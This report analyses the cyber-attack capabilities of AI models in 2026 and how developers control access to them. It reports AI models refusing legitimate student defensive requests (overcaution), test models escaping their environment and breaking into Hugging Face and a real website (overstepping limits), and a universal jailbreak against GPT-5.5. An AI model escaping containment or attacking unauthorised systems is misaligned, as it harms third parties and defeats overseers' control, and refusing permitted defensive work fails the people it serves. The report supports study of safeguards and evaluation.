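The ExploitGym gain doesn't by itself show how much skill GPT-5.5's refusals were hiding, because a model can score higher either by attempting more tasks or by succeeding at more of those it attempts. In an invented example, a standard model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves half of the other 80, for a score of 40. A version that refuses nothing and still solves half would score 50, but so would a version that still refuses 20 and has learned to solve 50 of the other 80.

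The pattern across the three tests doesn't settle the question either, because the largest gain came in exploit writing, where refusals are probably most common and extra training would probably help most.

Some evidence suggests that the scores differ because of skill rather than refusals. The next standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests but still beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench in the standard setting. A model that refuses a direct request for an attack may therefore cooperate on a benchmark task, and GPT-5.5 may have lost few ExploitGym points to refusals. OpenAI also credits specialised training for GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on another internal test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Evidently, further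 training can lower some scores while raising others.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing the May preview on the same benchmarks. The preview's lead over GPT-5.5 would mostly reflect its greater permissiveness, and the full version's lead over the preview would mostly reflect the later training. In the June announcement, OpenAI compares the full version only with GPT-5.5.

Reporting refusals next to each score would also help. When OpenAI uses biology tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. In the invented example, that rule would raise the standard model's score from 40 to 60. The higher score overstates what the model can do, but the true figure must lie between the two.

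Scores also depend on the test setup. When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 flaws, or about 13%. OpenAI reported almost twice that rate for the same model and didn't explain the difference in its June announcement. The difference is about as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview: similar scores, different access

AISI compared GPT-5.5 with other leading models on 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks cover reverse engineering, attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. The table shows the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and who could use each model at the end of April.

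| Model | Expert-level pass rate | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | General sale, with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | About 50 selected organisations |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | General sale, with safeguards |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | General sale, with safeguards |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to show that it is the better model. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks in AISI's earlier evaluation, so a change in the tasks or the setup can apparently move a score by more than the gap between the two. Both models lead the others by much more, at least 16 points. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3.

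The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Two companies reached the same level within weeks, which suggests that neither depended on a secret method. But OpenAI had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities in the same year and may well have kept that training for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker evidence for the by-product explanation than Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on security tasks.

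OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos differed far more in access than in skill. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available. OpenAI also had many more approved users than Anthropic.

An ordinary GPT-5.5 customer still couldn't use most of this skill directly. AISI stressed that its results don't necessarily reflect what the public can get, and in ExploitGym the default filters blocked every exploit attempt. But Digital Watch reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. A skilled attacker may therefore have been able to get much closer to the model's full capability at launch than the blocked ExploitGym runs suggest.

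### Deciding by content

A developer can decide what to allow by looking at the request or by looking at the person who makes it. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, argue for starting with the request, because attackers can lie about their purpose. They worked with security practitioners to develop five ratings for a request:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
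- how much expertise the answer would require
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

The raters ignore what the user says about their intent. A developer then turns the ratings into rules. A very strict policy might allow only requests with low potential harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders, while a looser one might also allow riskier requests that legitimate users make often.

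These ratings can separate requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making software start automatically, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put them in the same category. The experts rated the Windows question as less harmful, technically easier and much more common among legitimate users, so a developer could reasonably let a model answer it but refuse the Cisco question.

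A content rule has the advantage of treating everyone alike. A student or a volunteer maintainer gets the same answer as a large security firm, without handing over an identity document. It also doesn't depend on an account staying under the control of the verified user.

One weakness is that an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Experts also sometimes disagree about the ratings, and a developer would need an automatic system to apply them to millions of requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim that the ratings are objective measurements.

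Even perfect ratings don't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who needs the same exploit, so Linder and colleagues suggest adding access tiers based on verified identity.

### Deciding by identity

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the same problem, using the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". OpenAI looks for evidence outside the conversation by verifying users. This also lets the company hold someone responsible, and it can suspend accounts that break the rules.

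OpenAI uses both methods. It sorts requests by content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and uses a customer's status to determine how much of the high-risk group they can access. In February, OpenAI said it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, because joining the programme might not suit everyone. That plan would leave most customers under content rules and reserve identity checks for specialists.

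The best evidence of how refusals hinder defenders comes from a student competition. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Refusal rates were highest for requests to secure systems against attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%). The models refused no requests for log analysis.

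The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but students who typed "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier help. A further analysis suggests that refusals depended on more than particular words. A classifier given a numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One given only whether a request contained offensive terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572.

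The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the requests that had them, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them too.

In the study, requests with both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation were refused half the time. This is the study's most striking figure but also its least reliable, because the published rates imply that only about ten of the 2,390 conversations had both.

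The overall rate also needs care because it counts vague or generic answers as refusals and comes from three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama 3.3 (6.6%). Current models have different training and separate classifiers, so these percentages don't apply to them. But in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still met high refusal rates across leading models.

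These results support both better content rules and identity checks. A model that refuses to help secure a server has misjudged the content of the request, and better rules would fix that. The results on authorisation favour identity checks, because anyone can type a claim to be authorised and a model has good reason to ignore it. A verified account gives the developer evidence that a user can't produce just by typing.

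### Objections to identity checks

Identity checks exclude some legitimate defenders. OpenAI says it wants to avoid arbitrary decisions about access and prefers objective criteria that it can apply automatically. That works reasonably well for the middle level, where an individual can apply, but less well at the top level, where OpenAI offered the first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. This left out many independent researchers who also write exploits to prove that flaws are real.

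OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data or who use another company's platform to reach the models, because it then sees less about who is using the models and why. Some of the organisations with the most sensitive systems may therefore find it hardest to qualify.

Checks can also admit the wrong people. According to OpenAI, a malicious applicant could pass the vetting, the outside company that verifies identities could make a mistake, or a banned user could return under a new name. Verifying someone's identity also reveals little about what they intend to do. If OpenAI approved 5,000 people and was right about 99.9% of them (both numbers are invented), five would still be malicious, and a few skilled attackers can do a great deal of harm.

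An attacker can avoid the vetting by taking over an approved account. OpenAI has tightened its rules against this more than once, and in August it announced that every individual account in the programme, by then part of Daybreak, would need a hardware security key from 1 September. The key makes it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but it doesn't help if the attacker already controls the user's computer.

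Insiders are harder to stop because they have real credentials and jobs in security. OpenAI lets companies request access for a team, so it depends partly on employers to know their staff. Monitoring can catch some abuse, but this is harder among approved users than among the public, because penetration testers routinely write exploits and ordinary customers rarely do. OpenAI also acknowledges that false alarms can delay the detection of malicious users, and security professionals will probably set off many false alarms.

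Identity checks still have some value despite these objections. A criminal who has to pass vetting, protect a false identity and work under monitoring needs more effort and takes more risk than one who only has to open an account. But the checks are safest when approval unlocks only a limited set of tasks, because a criminal who is wrongly approved then gets access to less.

OpenAI also tries to limit what its latest model for approved users will do once they have access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Training the model to stay in scope could keep an honest tester's agent from straying into someone else's network, but it offers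 less protection against an insider, who can lie to the model about the scope.

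## GPT-6 Astra: what testers measured and what the public can use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying customers were due to get access within days. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI put a model with at least comparable cyber skill on general sale and relied on safeguards to keep that skill from ordinary customers.

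### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two conditions for a Critical rating, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

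A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added defences and closed the easy ways in.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its summary follows the first condition, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

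OpenAI describes the configuration behind this evidence as Daybreak Blue access, which ordinary customers don't get. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the main exploit benchmarks and the expert tests were run without production safeguards.

### Benchmark results

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known browser-engine flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newer ExploitBench set (20 recent flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
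| ExploitGym (869 known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering, one attempt) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets, nearly all with zero-days) | 1 solved | 10 solved |

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of turning a known flaw into an exploit. Astra got a perfect score even at its lowest reasoning setting, which means it ran its own code at least once in all 41 tasks. Mythos Preview did this on 18 flaws in the original test, but it had three attempts at each, while OpenAI allowed Astra five.

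OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this result, since the model may have seen material about these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw that testers gave it, then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to run its code. An attacker could still benefit from this kind of recall, but it is weak evidence of how well a model handles new flaws.

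OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. This sevenfold gap overstates Astra's lead because the benchmark's limit on turns held GPT-5.6 Sol back. With fewer such limits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's lead a little over threefold. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%.

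During these runs Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Contamination can't easily explain that, because the software's maintainers didn't yet know about the flaws.

ExploitGym shows a smaller gain, from 30.3% to 42.4%, but many of its flaws don't allow code execution either. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of the flaws do. If that's right, Astra exploited between 61% and 71% of those.

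SRE-Bench tests how well models reverse-engineer compiled programs. Its designers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately, so a model can't have read about them beforehand. Astra's large lead on it matters because attackers often lack their target's source code.

OpenAI has not disclosed enough to tell how much of the improvement came from cyber-specific training. The system card describes Astra's data and training in general terms, as OpenAI did for earlier models, and mentions no security exercises. Ordinary coding scores don't settle the question either, because the gains were uneven. Astra scored 20.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, but only 1.4 points higher on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering.

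### The browser and the operating system

Benchmarks of known flaws can't show that a model meets the first Critical condition, which requires zero-days in hardened systems. OpenAI's security experts tested this more directly by running Astra against widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, common research tools and web access, and could use up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the problem in parallel.

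In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

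In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need ordinary user access to the machine to use it. OpenAI first described the exploit as combining several flaws, but two days later the system card described it as using only one.

Two targets are not "many" systems, and although OpenAI's other tests, including Sandbox Bench, add more zero-days, their targets are mostly single components, such as programs that read a particular file format. OpenAI evidently judged that a model able to break a current browser and a hardened kernel could break many other systems too. That is reasonable because browsers and kernels are among the best-defended software in common use. Outsiders can't check the details, however, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and exploits while the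 maintainers fix the flaws.

### Irregular's assessment

The security firm Irregular tested Astra independently, in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model a security objective involving current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route to the objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

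| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0 | 0 |

Irregular set the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and below Elite those levels don't match the results well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The overall rise is therefore more informative than the score at any one level.

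Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database that would let an attacker with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it and read its data. Another was a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for that test, so a real attack would need a second exploit. A third, much less serious flaw let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

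Irregular also tested Astra on multi-stage attacks using its CyScenarioBench, where the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Its success rate on short evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. If Astra is no better than its predecessor at staying hidden, its progress on networks without active defenders may overstate what it could do on a monitored network.

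Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have given the model less time and fewer parallel agents. Since both Critical conditions refer to hardened targets, Irregular's findings alone would only weakly support the rating.

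### Zero Energy

Three months after the release, AISI published stronger evidence on the second Critical condition, which concerns whole attacks. Its earlier cyber ranges had a built-in weak path for a model to find. For Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, AISI tried to build a secure network and left no deliberate way in.

AISI spent five months on the range, with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for offices, system management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines.

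The model starts on a computer with network access but no login for any Windows domain. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November and also rated it Critical. AISI tested a pre-release version. The run counts, times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

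| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

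Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. The larger uncertainty is how often Astra would succeed against other well-built networks, because every run attacked the same one.

AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, a kind of behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The second Critical condition requires novel strategies, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

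Several features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. A misconfigured router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The software lacked the latest patches. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the automated protection was the only active defence.

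In other ways Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than a typical company, because it had no forgotten old systems and no employees to trick. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now depend on cloud services, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

The router mistake weakens the claim that Astra defeated a hardened network. But it doesn't explain why Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol failed every time on the same range. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human directing the model could improve on these results. After the results came out, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

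AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for all these runs, so an ordinary customer who spends $168 on model usage can't expect to reproduce the attack.

### What Daybreak Blue unlocks

At launch, ordinary customers could use Astra to review code for security flaws and write patches. It would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue.

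OpenAI measured how often each model fully completed security tasks at both levels.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits, but its default version completed slightly fewer of these tasks. Members of the public who simply ask OpenAI's best model for an exploit get about as much help as before. Almost all of the improvement went to approved users.

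Daybreak Blue brought both models to 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Even with it, Astra completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's advanced requests, which involve the kind of work the company trains its specialised cyber models to do.

These completion rates are for direct requests meant to check that the safeguards don't hinder defenders. They don't measure what a person could extract by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

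### The default safeguards and the 91.5% figure

OpenAI separately tested how well the models resist disguised requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in an adversarial cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The evaluation uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. This puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, and the gap between it and Astra would probably be smaller with prompts designed for Astra. Astra may also have merely learned to recognise its training examples. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data.

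OpenAI measured the 91.5% by testing the model on fixed prompts, without the classifiers that also protect the product, so it isn't the share of real attacks that OpenAI stops. The complete system should block more, but a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. As an illustration, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapt over several turns, and reports that Astra did better than earlier models there too.

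The score also doesn't measure how useful a successful answer would be or how often Astra refuses honest users, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

In the public version, a type of classifier also monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if it appears to be turning harmful. A separate check then determines whether to block it. OpenAI also screens all conversations with two-stage monitoring like that used for GPT-5.3-Codex. For customers outside the trusted access programme, this monitoring blocks large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the development of exploit chains.

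For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. The monitoring also takes in more context, which helps catch an attack spread over many requests. These measures depend on linking activity to one customer, which is harder if an attacker uses several accounts.

OpenAI's own searches for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it added protections against them. Four private testing firms then found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which part of the system had blocked each request. Their results are better evidence about the whole product than the 91.5% figure, but they cover only the period of testing.

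OpenAI also uses a system that monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested. The system reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. It runs while the model works instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to security.

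### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had tightened its controls partly because of an incident two months before Astra's release. In July 2026, it was running internal cyber tests on several models without its product safeguards. Models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym tasks.

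*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but Astra was not. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

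In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the test without safeguards. It did so because a tester can't measure the limit of a model's capabilities while classifiers block the attempts. Switching off safeguards for a test is also an access decision, because it creates a version of the model with few restrictions. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the isolation of the test environment. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

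The same problem arises when a developer gives outside testers a less restricted model. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access during a test, and models from OpenAI and another lab acted outside the permitted network. At Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and what isolation, monitoring and stopping rules it expects from testers.

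OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks. It then applied stricter rules to Astra. Staff had to run each version through alignment tests before using it internally, and a monitoring system could alert a person to stop a task. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

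Test results conflict on whether Astra itself is less likely than earlier models to attack systems without authorisation. In a simulation OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI simulated every action and had turned off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour. The two tests used different scenarios, and OpenAI warns in its system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

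## Open-weight models: capability without lasting access control

OpenAI could monitor Astra's users and decide who got Daybreak Blue because it controlled the copies of the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. From then on, the model's usefulness to attackers depends almost entirely on how the developer trained it and on what other people add.

### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

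An open-weight model's refusals are part of its weights, so anyone with a copy can train them away. The developer also can't revoke access to a private copy by closing an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, stresses that this loss of control is permanent, because people can share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them.

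Some recent open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working browser exploit without mentioning a victim. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

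An unverified user with enough computing power can therefore get roughly the same capability from an open model as testers can. A developer could try to limit what the model can do by leaving out cyber training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, but anyone who downloads an open model can add that training later. Researchers can measure how much capability this would add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

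Developers had usually tested how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone has retrained it. So before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers took the role of a skilled attacker to find out how dangerous they could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

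The researchers reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while largely preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity training used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college or unrated level. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five small cyber ranges.

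The extra cyber training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of improving the score, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

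The gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals did not help there. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and further training on a few hundred security puzzles did not fix these problems.

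In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. The study could therefore show that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous, but not whether it was the strongest open-weight model for attackers.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Much of the argument concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models. Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together bring open models to a dangerous level. They also acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, so a better-prepared attacker might have gained more.

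The study's method is still useful, but its scores are out of date. o3 was well below OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability, and open models have since completed simulated intrusions much harder than the cyber ranges where gpt-oss scored zero.

### What cyber training adds to an open model

Outside researchers can train an open-weight model on security tasks and test it before and after, an experiment that is missing for Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

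In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this without any working challenges to practise on. They collected 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved capture-the-flag challenges. One copy of a language model then played the competitor, while another used the write-up to imitate the computer's responses. The researchers kept the transcripts that ended with the right flag and trained other models on 9,464 of them.

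The same team also built 658 working challenges for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two open models attempted them, and the team trained models on 486 transcripts of successful attempts. The table shows how many of 323 test challenges each model solved with one try, before and after training. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and their sizes are in billions of parameters.

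| Model | Before | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero raised the number of challenges the largest model solved from 71 to 108. CTF-Dojo raised it to 103 with about a twentieth as many transcripts, so a modest number of good transcripts was enough for most of the gain. The team excluded material that overlapped with the tests, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

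The trained models still did poorly on hard tasks. After Cyber-Zero training, the largest model solved 82.4% of the high-school challenges but only 13.5% of the university ones and 17.5% of the professional ones. Part of the gain may have come from learning to use the test software, since the training transcripts followed its format. A third group of models, trained on the same number of transcripts of ordinary computer work in that format, would have helped to separate this effect from gains in security skill.

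Cyber-Zero also tested models that other researchers had trained heavily to repair software. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the challenges, while a related general model of the same size solved 23.2%. Security training raised the repair model's score to 26.3%. Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion that debugging skill does not transfer to security seems too strong. They found that the smallest repair model, which solved nothing, had trouble following basic instructions, so narrow training may have damaged these models generally. Opus 5 improved at both coding and exploits without deliberate cyber training, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that the skills don't transfer.

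Newer experiments also show uneven gains. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write exploits for published flaws. The model's score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, but did not improve on path traversal flaws, which let an attacker read files outside a program's intended folder. *CyberForge* (2026) trained the smallest of three Gemma 4 models, Google's open models, on transcripts from stronger models. The small model's score on security tasks in C and C++ software rose from 6.0% to at most 10.7%, while the largest of the three scored 58.0% without this training.

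That last comparison suggests why gpt-oss gained so little and Qwen3 so much. Qwen3 had little training as an agent, so any practice at long terminal tasks probably helped. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss that practice. Training on a stronger model's transcripts worked well for Qwen3 but did nothing for gpt-oss. Cyber training seems to help most when a model's general agent skills are weak, although it could matter more for exploit writing, which capture-the-flag tasks cover only partly. The clear gains all come from small models, and an attacker who retrained one of the leading open models of late 2026 might see a different result.

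Such improvement can take little computing power. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's score on the high-school challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a common AI chip. Testing an open model on its release day can therefore underestimate what attackers will be able to do with it a few weeks later.

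### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The estimate comes partly from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and exploitation, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

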